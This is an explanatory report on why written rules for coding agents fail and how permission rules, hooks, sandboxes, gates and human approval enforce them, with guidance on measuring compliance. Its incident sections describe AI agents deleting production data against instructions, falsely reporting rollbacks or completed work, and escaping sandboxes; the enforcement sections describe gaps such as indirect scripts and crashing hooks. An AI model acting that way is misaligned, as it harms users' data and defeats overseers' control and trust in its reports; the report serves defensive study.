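The replay cost covers the model's work but not the hours a person needs to find old failures, reconstruct the tasks and judge the results. It is also low because there were few runs. To show with 95% confidence that a failure now happens less than 5% of the time, a team would need about 72 runs without a failure. At the same price per run, that is about $8.50 per rule, or $330 for a file with 39 rules. The coding tasks in the ETH Zurich study cost about ten times as much per attempt with Claude Code. Retesting every rule after each new model would be expensive, so a team might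 retest only rules that cause trouble, for example by slowing the agent down or contradicting other rules.

An agent's mistake is an obvious reason to add a rule, and vendors encourage users to do so. Anthropic's documentation, which dos Santos and colleagues quote, advises users to update CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Nothing comparable prompts users to delete a rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends noting beside each rule which model made it necessary and when to test it again, and Chakrabarti suggests recording the reason for the rule. All of this would fit on one line when somebody adds the rule and could save a long investigation later.

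Some rules shouldn't be deleted even if the agent passes every replay without them. A ban on wiping a production database guards against something that might happen once in thousands of sessions, so 72 clean runs would provide little evidence that the ban is unnecessary. Chakrabarti advises excluding safety-related instructions from automated deletion and having a person approve any other deletions.

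## What has happened when a written prohibition was the only safeguard?

Agents have deleted live databases, broken a running service and published an internal result despite written instructions that should have stopped them. In two of the four cases below, written instructions were almost the only protection for a company's data, and the vendors later added safeguards in software. These cases show that written rules can fail and the damage that can result, but not how often such failures happen.

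### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs apps from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze". Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), and SFist (2025) quotes a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

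The agent deleted the live app's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

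Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible". After the incident, Replit introduced a separate database for development, which would have kept the agent away from the live one. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the code. This suggests that the freeze had existed only as an instruction.

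### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental companies. The AI code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credentials problem. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database, and deleting it also erased the backups.

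The instruction is less clear than some of the coverage suggests. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes a ban on destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. But the rule that PocketOS's founder, Crane, quotes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* bans destructive "git commands", which are commands for a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, though most people would understand that its purpose did.

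The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane wrote the post at that stage. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware, so PocketOS lost only about three days of normal operation.

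A narrower access token or a delay on deletions could have prevented or limited the damage. The agent used a token that Crane had created for managing web domains, but the token gave access to the whole Railway account. Abdelwahab concedes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed but that the company hadn't made the choice obvious. Railway also delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person made them in its dashboard, but it carried out a program's request immediately.

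Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) confirms that the company extended the 48-hour delay on volume deletion to programs because of this incident. An agent can still delete a volume, but somebody now has two days to notice and undo it. Railway also now delays the deletion of backups and is reconsidering how it presents token permissions.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault, and both have a stake in the answer because Crane had already contacted lawyers. They agree that the token was valid and that Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". The post also mentions the failure of a software control, a Cursor mode meant to restrict the agent to planning. An agent ran commands despite the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in that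 mode.

### A ban that covered half the damage

In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, to patch a live web service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which kept the system from starting. It then claimed to have reversed the change, but the change was still there.

The agent also added a library that didn't work on the hosting platform, which crashed the live service and forced an emergency rollback. The developer lost several hours. Because the instruction allowed additions, perfect compliance would have prevented only the first fault, as would a check that rejected edits to existing files. A trial run on the same platform might have revealed the second fault before release. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which describes the case, does not mention any later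 change to the product.

### A result that OpenAI wanted on Slack only

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During an evaluation, it found a faster way to train a small language model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's submission instructions instead and opened a public pull request on GitHub.

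In this case, a sandbox backed up the written instruction. The sandbox was an isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, but the model spent about an hour finding a way past its restrictions. Earlier models also attempted the GitHub submission but gave up when the sandbox stopped them. Someone who checked only where those models' results ended up would have concluded that they had obeyed the instruction.

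The harm was small but could not be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record submissions.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews the whole run, not just single actions, and can pause the run so the user can inspect it. OpenAI had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them. When it replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, but it didn't give rates of circumvention for before or after the pause.

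### GPT-6.1 Astra

The problem has continued with newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

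Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission. The model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, for example by failing to disclose accurately what it had done. It was less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence was also decisive in the GitHub case, so training an agent to finish more difficult tasks may make it more likely to exceed its limits.

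The decision shows that compliance doesn't necessarily improve with each version. But the reports, which mostly relay a Wall Street Journal article, contain no failure rates. They also don't show how many failures broke an explicit prohibition, and an agent can exceed its authority without breaking one.

A separate incident that month shows the limits of monitoring. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model got past a restriction that should have kept it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

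### 547 failures from public bug reports

Al Hasan and Biswas built the largest collection of such failures in these sources. They gathered 16,586 issues, which are public reports from users, from the official GitHub repositories of 13 code models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789. One of the researchers and two other annotators read those and confirmed 547 failures during ordinary use. In two trial batches, the annotators agreed almost perfectly on how to classify the issues.

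The classification has 33 types of failure, and the table shows the six most common. One issue can belong to several types, so the shares can't be added together.

| Type | What it covers | Issues | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | Breaking an explicit instruction from the user | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deleting data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
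| Authorisation bypass | Getting around access limits or permission settings | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | Losing track of the state of the work or of earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception | Claiming to have done something without evidence of doing it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Producing false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 | 9.7% |

The first type combines rules in a context file, such as CLAUDE.md, with instructions that a user typed into the chat, so the 40.4% isn't the share of failures in which an agent broke a rule in a context file. Many of the other failures involved no prohibition. In one, Claude Code chose an expensive cloud database for a small development project, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

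Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. The critical rating is fairly broad, covering both the $2,400 bill and the deletion of more than 3,000 lines of working code. People are also more likely to report a deleted project than a minor annoyance, so severe cases are probably overrepresented.

More than 65% of the failures happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up software. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that letting an agent change a codebase makes a serious failure more likely. This is plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them. But the share may be high because developers use agents most often for these two kinds of work, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their data can't give the risk per task.

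### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Bug trackers and news reports, like developers' complaints in forums, leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the 134 destructive operations collected don't establish a rate. The rate would be about one in 7,500 if they came from a million sessions, and about one in 7.5 million if they came from a billion.

The count of failures is also incomplete because companies may deal with incidents privately. A popular product also attracts more reports, even if it is no more dangerous than its competitors. The monthly number of failure labels in the collection rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July. Agents may have become less reliable, but more people may also have started using them or reporting their problems.

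Changes in the mix of failures are somewhat more informative. Contextual forgetting fell from 22 labels in September 2025 to 7 in December, although December had 179 labels in total. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that longer context windows may explain the decline, but they couldn't test this because many reports don't name the model version.

Incidents also can't show that a written prohibition had no effect. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions until compaction, so an instruction may hold many times before it fails. An incident does show how much harm one failure can cause. That can be enough to justify a protection with few drawbacks, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, even if nobody knows how often it will be needed.

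### The agent's explanation afterwards

After each database deletion, the user asked the agent what had happened and published its answers. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". In what Crane presents as a written confession, Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given.

These answers are weak evidence of why the agents acted. A model generates them after the event, from a conversation that now includes the damage and the user's question. Apart from any reasoning saved in that conversation, it has no record of what led to the earlier command. It is likely to write an apology that admits to panic or carelessness, whatever the actual cause was.

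Some of the agents' factual claims were also wrong. Replit's agent said that a rollback wouldn't work, and Claude Code said it had reversed a change that was still in place. Cursor's agent said it had broken the rule about git commands, although it hadn't used git for the deletion. An agent's explanation can still suggest what to check. For example, the command log could show whether Cursor's agent had looked up which environments used the volume before deleting it.

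Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" to describe what an agent claims in its output, not what the agent intended. They are less cautious when they analyze causes. They quote an agent's statement that it "tried to blame the user", and attribute 244 failures to the agent giving an instruction too little priority. The annotators inferred these causes from bug reports, usually without a record of the agent's internal steps, so saying that an agent gave an instruction too little priority mostly restates that it didn't follow the instruction.

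Reasoning that a model writes before or during an action is better evidence than an apology written afterwards, because only the reasoning could have influenced the action. In another of OpenAI's incidents, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and it wrote in its reasoning at the time that it was working around a security check.

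## What does enforcement by software add, and which rules can it cover?

Enforcement means that software outside the model blocks or rejects an action, whatever the model decides. For example, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions protects a database regardless of an agent's instructions or how it interpreted them. Enforcement can make a rule hold far more reliably than text can, but only if a program can recognise a violation. Most security rules that developers write don't match any control that comes with the agent. Developers can build their own checks for many of these rules, but the checks miss some violations, raise false alarms and need upkeep.

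### One forbidden command, five controls

Suppose a team wants to stop an agent from running `npm publish`, which uploads a package to the public npm registry. It could do so at five points.

A permission rule is a harness setting that allows an action, denies it or makes the harness ask the user. If `Bash(npm publish *)` is on its deny list, Claude Code checks each shell command against that pattern and refuses any that match. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, it applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a rule that allows all npm commands doesn't cancel the ban. It also splits joined commands and strips some common wrappers, so the pattern should also catch `npm test && npm publish` and `timeout 30 npm publish`.

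A hook can test conditions that a pattern can't express, such as which branch of the code the agent is working on. Before running a command, Claude Code passes it to the hook's script. If the script exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the command and gives the model the script's error message. But Anthropic warns that the action goes ahead if the script exits with any other error code. A bug that crashes the script could therefore allow `npm publish` to run.

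A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a command can reach. Blocking the npm registry would make `npm publish` fail, but it would also stop ordinary installations, because the agent normally downloads libraries from the same registry. Anthropic says that in one of Claude Code's sandbox modes, a command that needs a blocked address goes back to the usual permission process, so the user may get a prompt instead of a firm refusal.

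A commit check inspects changes to the code when the agent commits or submits them. It doesn't stop the agent from running `npm publish`, because that command uploads a package without changing the code. The check could reject a new release script that contains the command, but it is better suited to rules about what the code may contain.

An external gate is a program between the agent and a service. npm uses one kind of web request to download packages and another to upload them, so a gate in front of the registry can allow downloads and refuse uploads. The registry's own access control also stops an agent without a publishing token from publishing.

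These controls differ most when the agent runs the command indirectly. If it runs `./release.sh`, a script that contains `npm publish`, the deny rule doesn't match, because those words aren't in the command. The hook also misses the command unless its author made it read scripts. The sandbox and the gate still apply, since the upload has to cross the network however it started. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, permission rules run inside the Claude Code process, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on a command and every process it starts.

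### How many security rules have a ready-made control

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) studied 481 CLAUDE.md files from public repositories. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" and "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and looked for a matching control in Claude Code's documentation. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 extracts without seeing the model's answers.

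| Who judged the match | Security rules with a matching control |
|---|---|
| Language model, all 870 rules | 16.6% |
| One practitioner, accepting partial matches | 14.3% |
| Both practitioners, requiring a match for the whole rule | 4.4% |

The estimate depends mostly on how closely the control has to match the rule. A deny rule fully covers "never run npm publish", but it doesn't cover "run npm publish only when cutting a release" because it would also block the release.

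Yan prefers the 4.4% figure, but it may understate what the built-in controls can do. An ask rule would pause every `npm publish` so that a person could confirm it was part of a release. Yan doesn't count this as a match, although he does count an ask rule for "commit and push only when asked". A team might reasonably use an ask rule in both cases.

"Never put customer secrets in logs" is far harder to enforce than the ban on publishing, though the two rules look similar. Suppose the agent adds a line that logs the full request whenever a payment fails. The agent runs no forbidden command, edits a file it is allowed to edit, and writes no secret into the code. A card number reaches the log only when a customer's payment fails, possibly weeks after the agent finished. A scanner could flag the new line only if somebody had already defined which values are secret and which outputs are logs.

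Developers can't tell from a rule's wording whether a control exists for it. The language model found a matching control for 23% of the rules whose first rule word was "never", 19% of those with "do not" and 25% of those with "always", and the margins of error overlap. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only" channel because developers get no feedback on whether anything enforces a rule, and suggests that harnesses show this information beside each rule.

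The 4% to 16% range covers only the rules that the extraction program found in the first collection of files. When one of the practitioners read 50 files in full, the program had found only 63 of their 95 security rules. On a second collection, the language model found matches for 25.1% of rules, though nobody checked those labels by hand. Yan also counted a rule as unmatched if enforcing it needed new code, such as a hook or a secret scanner. The study therefore shows how rarely developers can enforce a rule just by switching on a setting, and it understates how many rules software can enforce.

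### Turning sentences into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that writes such code automatically. The system splits an instruction file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't become a rule for the whole project. A language model rewrites each instruction as a complete rule and sorts it by how a program could check it. Claude Code then writes the check in Python, and the system test-runs it. Developers can read and edit the checks before using them.

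There are four kinds of check:

- For rules about commands, ContextCov intercepts the command before it runs.
- For rules about code, it parses the files and searches for forbidden patterns.
- For rules about structure, it maps which modules import which others and looks for forbidden links.
- For rules that need judgement, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

To enforce the rule "Use pnpm", ContextCov puts a program named `npm` in a folder that the shell searches first. When the agent runs `npm install`, the shell starts this substitute, which prints the rule and exits with an error. If a command is allowed, the substitute runs the real npm. An agent could get around this by calling the real npm by its full path. Sharma designed the system to correct mistakes, not to withstand an attacker.

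Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using OpenCode with GPT-5.2. A language model wrote an AGENTS.md file for each of the 12 projects, based on the project's documentation and settings. The agent attempted every task with the file alone, with the file and criticism from a second model, and with the file and ContextCov's checks. It had up to five rounds to correct its work when it received criticism or checks.

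| What the agent had | Final patches with no violation | Issues resolved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md alone | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| AGENTS.md and a critic model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| AGENTS.md and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

ContextCov used the same checks to give the agent feedback and to judge whether its final patch complied. The 88.3% is the share of patches that passed those checks after up to five rounds of correction, while the agent with AGENTS.md alone got no feedback. If a check didn't match its rule, a patch that passed it would still count as compliant. The result is good evidence that agents can usually fix a violation when a program points it out, but weaker evidence that they did what the people who wrote the rules meant. Yang and colleagues likewise found that telling agents which clause they had broken worked better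 than reminding them beforehand.

A final patch also doesn't show which commands the agent ran, so the comparison probably provides little evidence about rules such as "Use pnpm", even though ContextCov can enforce them.

The 50.3% for the critic model may be an error. Sharma reports that ContextCov's checks found 151 of the 300 patches clean, with an average of 1.01 violations, and reports the same two figures for the critic's verdict on those patches. The checks and the critic apply different standards and would be unlikely to agree so precisely, so one set of numbers may have been reported for both by mistake. Such an error wouldn't affect the comparison between ContextCov and AGENTS.md alone.

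With ContextCov, the agent resolved 13 more issues than with AGENTS.md alone. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031), though Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for their number. The extra rounds may have helped, but the critic model gave the agent just as many chances and brought no gain. The checks made an average run about 29% longer.

### A rules file and a gate in one experiment

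Dhuri set out to compare a rules file with a gate, and published the hypotheses and analysis code the day before the run. The four agents worked on small web applications with hidden tests under three conditions: no rules file, the 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule. Claude Code worked on 20 applications and the others on about 12 each. Dhuri turned off the harnesses' permission prompts, so the results don't show what those prompts would have stopped.

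The table gives the share of hidden tests passed at the end of each task.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex's score dropped because two rules about idempotency keys conflicted. Its applications rejected requests without a key, and the hidden tests never sent one, so its score fell on 6 of 12 applications. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

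In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests passed because they included the key. All 11 steps came from four applications, where a mistake in the first step carried over to later ones. Dhuri wrote the file, the tasks and the tests, and accepts that Codex's interpretation was defensible. The drop therefore shows how much one ambiguous line can hurt performance, not that rules files generally make Codex worse.

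A check for idempotency keys would not have avoided the problem, because whoever wrote it would have had to decide which requests needed a key. If they had chosen Codex's reading, the check would have led all four agents to fail the same tests.

A separate part of the experiment gave three of the agents, all except Gemini CLI, an opportunity to cross a boundary:

- A service refused a request, but its documentation described an older route marked "do not use".
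- The agent's token didn't work, but a more powerful token and a destructive administrator command were within reach.
- Text in the project told the agent to send its token to another address.
- A file recommended an invented package for a job that Python's standard library could do.

For the three boundaries that involved web requests, Dhuri placed a gate in front of the service. The gate had a list of forbidden requests for each application, and it returned an error for each one and logged it. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three without a file and two with the rules file. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked all 11 requests they included. In one run, the agent sent seven requests to the destructive route using four different methods.

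The gate's perfect record isn't surprising, because Dhuri knew the forbidden requests in advance and listed them. The low number of attempts is more informative. Claude Code and Codex made none in 60 steps, but the true rate could still be about 6%.

Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the no-file and rules-file conditions ran only with the gate, not also without it as planned. The results therefore can't show how often agents would have crossed these three boundaries with the rules file as the only safeguard. The neutral-file condition did run without a gate. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs, and the service itself refused them in three of those seven. The invented package never had a gate, and no agent added it in 15 runs without a file or 15 with the rules file.

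The title *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* thus claims more than the paper's data show. The clearest sign of the rules file's own effect even suggests that it helped. When a token was within reach, OpenCode used it in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which banned credentials that the agent hadn't received for the task, OpenCode tried to use such a credential in only one of five runs, and the gate stopped it. With so few runs and so many secondary measures, this is only a hint. How harnesses work and the incidents at Replit and PocketOS are better evidence that text doesn't block an action.

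### Gaps, false alarms and upkeep

A check covers only the cases its author anticipated. Anthropic's example is a permission rule meant to limit `curl`, a program for web requests, to GitHub addresses. The pattern fails to match if the command has an option before the address, uses `https` instead of `http`, stores the address in a variable or contains an extra space. A missed match on an allow list usually just causes another permission prompt, but on a deny list it can let the forbidden command through.

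Rules about files have similar gaps. A rule against reading `.env`, where many projects keep passwords, covers Claude Code's own file tools and common commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for that case, but the sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start, so a team needs both the rule and the sandbox.

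Stricter checks catch more violations but also block more legitimate work. Given the instruction "Use pnpm", ContextCov blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere, even if the author meant only one folder. To measure false alarms, Sharma ran the checks on existing code and had people review 384 of the 5,435 reported violations, of which about 83% were real. In Dhuri's experiment, different checkers raised 31 warnings about possible bugs in the agents' code, all of them false. Eight concerned database queries that inserted only a harmless constant.

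A false alarm takes a person time to dismiss, and it may also lead the agent to change correct code or look for a way around the check. Sharma argues that blocking can also be useful because it forces somebody to clarify a vague rule. Blocking can help with outdated rules too, since an outdated check is likely to stop work and get somebody's attention, whereas an agent may follow an outdated written instruction for months without anyone noticing.

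Checks still need upkeep, as written rules do. ContextCov rewrites a check when its instruction changes, but keeps the old check if only the code changes. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Configuration mistakes can also go unnoticed. Yan's reference table described one Claude Code setting as restricting access to folders when it grants access. Dhuri discovered more than two weeks after the run that the gate had been on when it should have been off. A team that left its gate off by mistake might notice only after an incident.

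### Approval by habit

A harness can also require a person's approval before the agent acts, which helps when a rule depends on something a program can't check, such as whether today is a release day. This works only if the person pays attention.

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, which attributes the figure to Anthropic's data. The figure probably comes from Anthropic's post on auto mode, because the newsletter also quotes a sentence about "approval fatigue" that appears there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a newer figure of 97%.

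A test by Anthropic is better evidence that people stop reading prompts than a high approval rate, which may only reflect that most prompts concern safe, routine commands. According to Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, which is a model that judges whether a command is risky, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall during the session.

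Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with this classifier, so independent results would be valuable. The classifier is another model making a judgement, so it isn't enforcement in the same sense as a deny rule, and it missed about one dangerous command in nine.

People may make better approval decisions when they have fewer, more important ones to make. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections probably reflect preferences about the work rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read the plans. Approval is therefore best used for rare actions with serious consequences, with enough detail for the person to judge them.

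### Matching rules to controls

No study has tested a complete division of rules between written instructions, software checks and human approval. The assignments below are based on what each control can inspect and how it tends to fail.

| Type of rule | Example | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that is never acceptable | Never run `npm publish` | Check: a deny rule, and no publishing token | A pattern catches the direct command, and the missing token stops indirect ones |
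| Command with a fixed alternative | Use pnpm, never npm | Text and check | The text avoids most failed attempts, and a hook can block the rest and name the alternative |
| Command that depends on a person's plans | Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | Human approval | The harness can recognise the command but not the occasion |
| File that is off limits | Don't read `.env` | Check: a deny rule and a sandbox | Each covers ways of reading the file that the other misses |
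| Recognisable pattern in code | Don't use `eval()` | Check at commit | A linter can find the pattern however the agent wrote the file |
| Boundary between modules | The interface must not import from the database layer | Check at commit | A program can trace the imports |
| Content whose meaning matters | Never put customer secrets in logs | Text, a partial check and human review | A scanner finds known patterns, but somebody has to judge the rest |
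| Scope or quality of the work | Do exactly what the task asks | Text and human review | No program can settle every reasonable disagreement about scope |
| Irreversible change to a live system | Don't delete production data | Check: no access by default; human approval for exceptions | One failure can cost too much, and exceptions are rare enough for a person to examine |

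## What would have to be measured before a rule could be trusted?

Before relying on a written rule, a team needs to measure how often its agent breaks that rule in the team's own work. McMillan found that compliance with even a single line varies with the task, the model and the project, so published rates can't replace the team's own test. Testing is easy for a rule whose breaches do little harm, but it can be impractical for a rule that guards against a rare disaster.

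### Defining a breach

Before testing a rule such as "use pnpm, never npm", a team has to list what counts as a breach. Read literally, the rule bans `npm test`, which installs nothing. A script that searches the command log only for `npm install` would miss the abbreviation `npm i`. The team could count any npm command that adds, updates or removes a library, even if another script starts it. It should also decide beforehand whether failed attempts count. They probably should, because the same command might succeed on another machine.

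The team then has to define when the rule applies, in this case whenever the agent changes the project's libraries. It should also report how many sessions ended with the agent asking a question instead of doing any work. In McMillan's experiment, Opus 4.7 wrote no code in 38 of its 150 sessions, which a compliance rate alone would not show.

Dang and colleagues built all 823 of their checks from these two parts. For example, one of SymPy's rules limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. The check for this rule selects every commit the agent made, then measures the first line of each message. The researchers tried each check on three invented cases: one that followed the rule, one that broke it, and one the rule didn't apply to.

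When measuring compliance, it is easy to forget to exclude cases where the rule doesn't apply. Of the 4,123 checking programs that Voria and colleagues accepted, 62.3% marked a commit as compliant when it touched no relevant file. The researchers filtered out such commits before scoring, but a team that skipped this step would count them as compliant.

Somebody also has to read the checks. Two experienced developers reviewed 150 checks that Dang and colleagues had generated and accepted 87.2%, so about one in eight was doubtful even though it had passed its three trial cases.

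### Running the same tasks with and without the rule

A compliance rate measured only with the rule in place includes things the agent would have done anyway. Suppose an agent uses pnpm 90% of the time with the rule, but would use it 85% of the time without the rule because it notices the project's pnpm files. The team can expect 90% compliance with the rule in place, but the rule accounts for only five percentage points of that. To decide whether the rule is worth keeping, the team needs to measure compliance both with and without it.

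Detecting a small difference takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 85% to 90%, a team would need about 680 independent runs of each version. A change from 60% to 80% would take about 80 runs of each.

The two versions should differ only in the rule. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old failures, both copies of the repository had the same neutral commit message, so the agent couldn't learn from the history which copy it was in. McMillan reset the repository to a fixed commit before every run and kept Claude Code from updating itself. Each run's record included the exact model name and a hash of the instruction files. Alternating between the two versions also makes sense, so that a change in the vendor's service affects both.

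The team should score the runs from the command log and the changed files, not from the agent's report, because such reports can be wrong, as Codex's were in Dhuri's experiment. Dhuri based verdicts only on records the agents couldn't alter, and did the first round of scoring without knowing which version had produced each result.

Checking the pnpm rule requires a command log as well as the changed files. An agent could run `npm install` and then delete the lock file that npm creates, and only the log would contain the command. Logs also make more rules testable. Voria and colleagues, who had no command logs, classed at most 44% of the instructions they extracted as clear, concrete and possible to check. In a sample that a person reviewed, the share was 27.7%.

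### How many runs are enough?

Claude Code doesn't let users fix the random choices a model makes, so the same task can end differently each time. If the agent follows a rule in 18 of 20 runs, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a range of true rates compatible with that result, runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 of 200 runs, the interval narrows to between about 85% and 93%.

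The simpler textbook formula, which assumes a bell curve, would give 77% to 103% for the 20 runs. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) warns against this formula for small samples. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values, but it also assumes that the runs are independent.

When no run breaks the rule, there is a useful shortcut. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

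upper bound on the breach rate = 3 / n

If a rule is never broken in n runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its breach rate is about 3/n. Twenty clean runs are therefore compatible with a breach rate of about 15%, and it takes about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%. A two-sided interval replaces the 3 with about 3.7, which is why ruling out a 5% failure rate took 72 runs rather than 60 in the discussion of old rules.

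An agent that meets the standard can still fail such a test. If it breaks the rule in 0.5% of runs, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a breach. A test that allows one breach needs about 470 runs. The team should choose between the two tests before it starts, because extending the test only after a bad result makes a false pass more likely.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays cost about 12 cents each, so 300 would cost about $36. In the ETH Zurich study, Claude Code cost about $1.30 per task with the developers' file, and 300 replays at that price would cost about $390.

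### Why 800 functions may count as 145

The calculations so far treat every observation as independent, but functions from the same session aren't independent. They share a task and a conversation, and an agent that overlooks the rule early may go on overlooking it. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how similar the results within a session are. It is 0 if they are no more similar than results from different sessions, and 1 if every function in a session has the same result.

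With m functions per session, the design effect is the factor by which the team has to divide its sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

For 50 sessions of 16 functions each, with a within-session correlation of r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5. The 800 functions then provide about as much information as 145 independent ones. At 90% compliance, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, rather than the 2 it would be if all 800 were independent.

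Adding sessions increases the effective sample size much more than lengthening them. Doubling the number of sessions raises it from 145 to 291. Doubling the number of functions per session raises it only to 155, and adding more functions could never raise it above 167.

The value 0.3 is an assumption. McMillan's main analysis allowed for similarity within sessions, but the paper doesn't report a correlation. Its results do show how much the unit of counting matters. For the first set of sessions without a rules file, McMillan gives an upper bound of 0.73% on unprompted markers, based on 0 of 524 functions. Those functions came from 50 sessions, and counting each session once raises the bound to 6%.

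Repeated runs of the same task have a similar problem. If a team runs 30 tasks ten times each and r is again 0.3, its 300 runs give about as much information as 81 independent runs. If none of them fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 4% rather than 1%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the effect of repetition on 99 programming problems. Repetition could narrow the intervals by at most 23%, while treating all the runs as independent misstated the uncertainty by a factor of about two. The paper recommends two or three runs per problem in a pilot and using most of the remaining budget for more problems.

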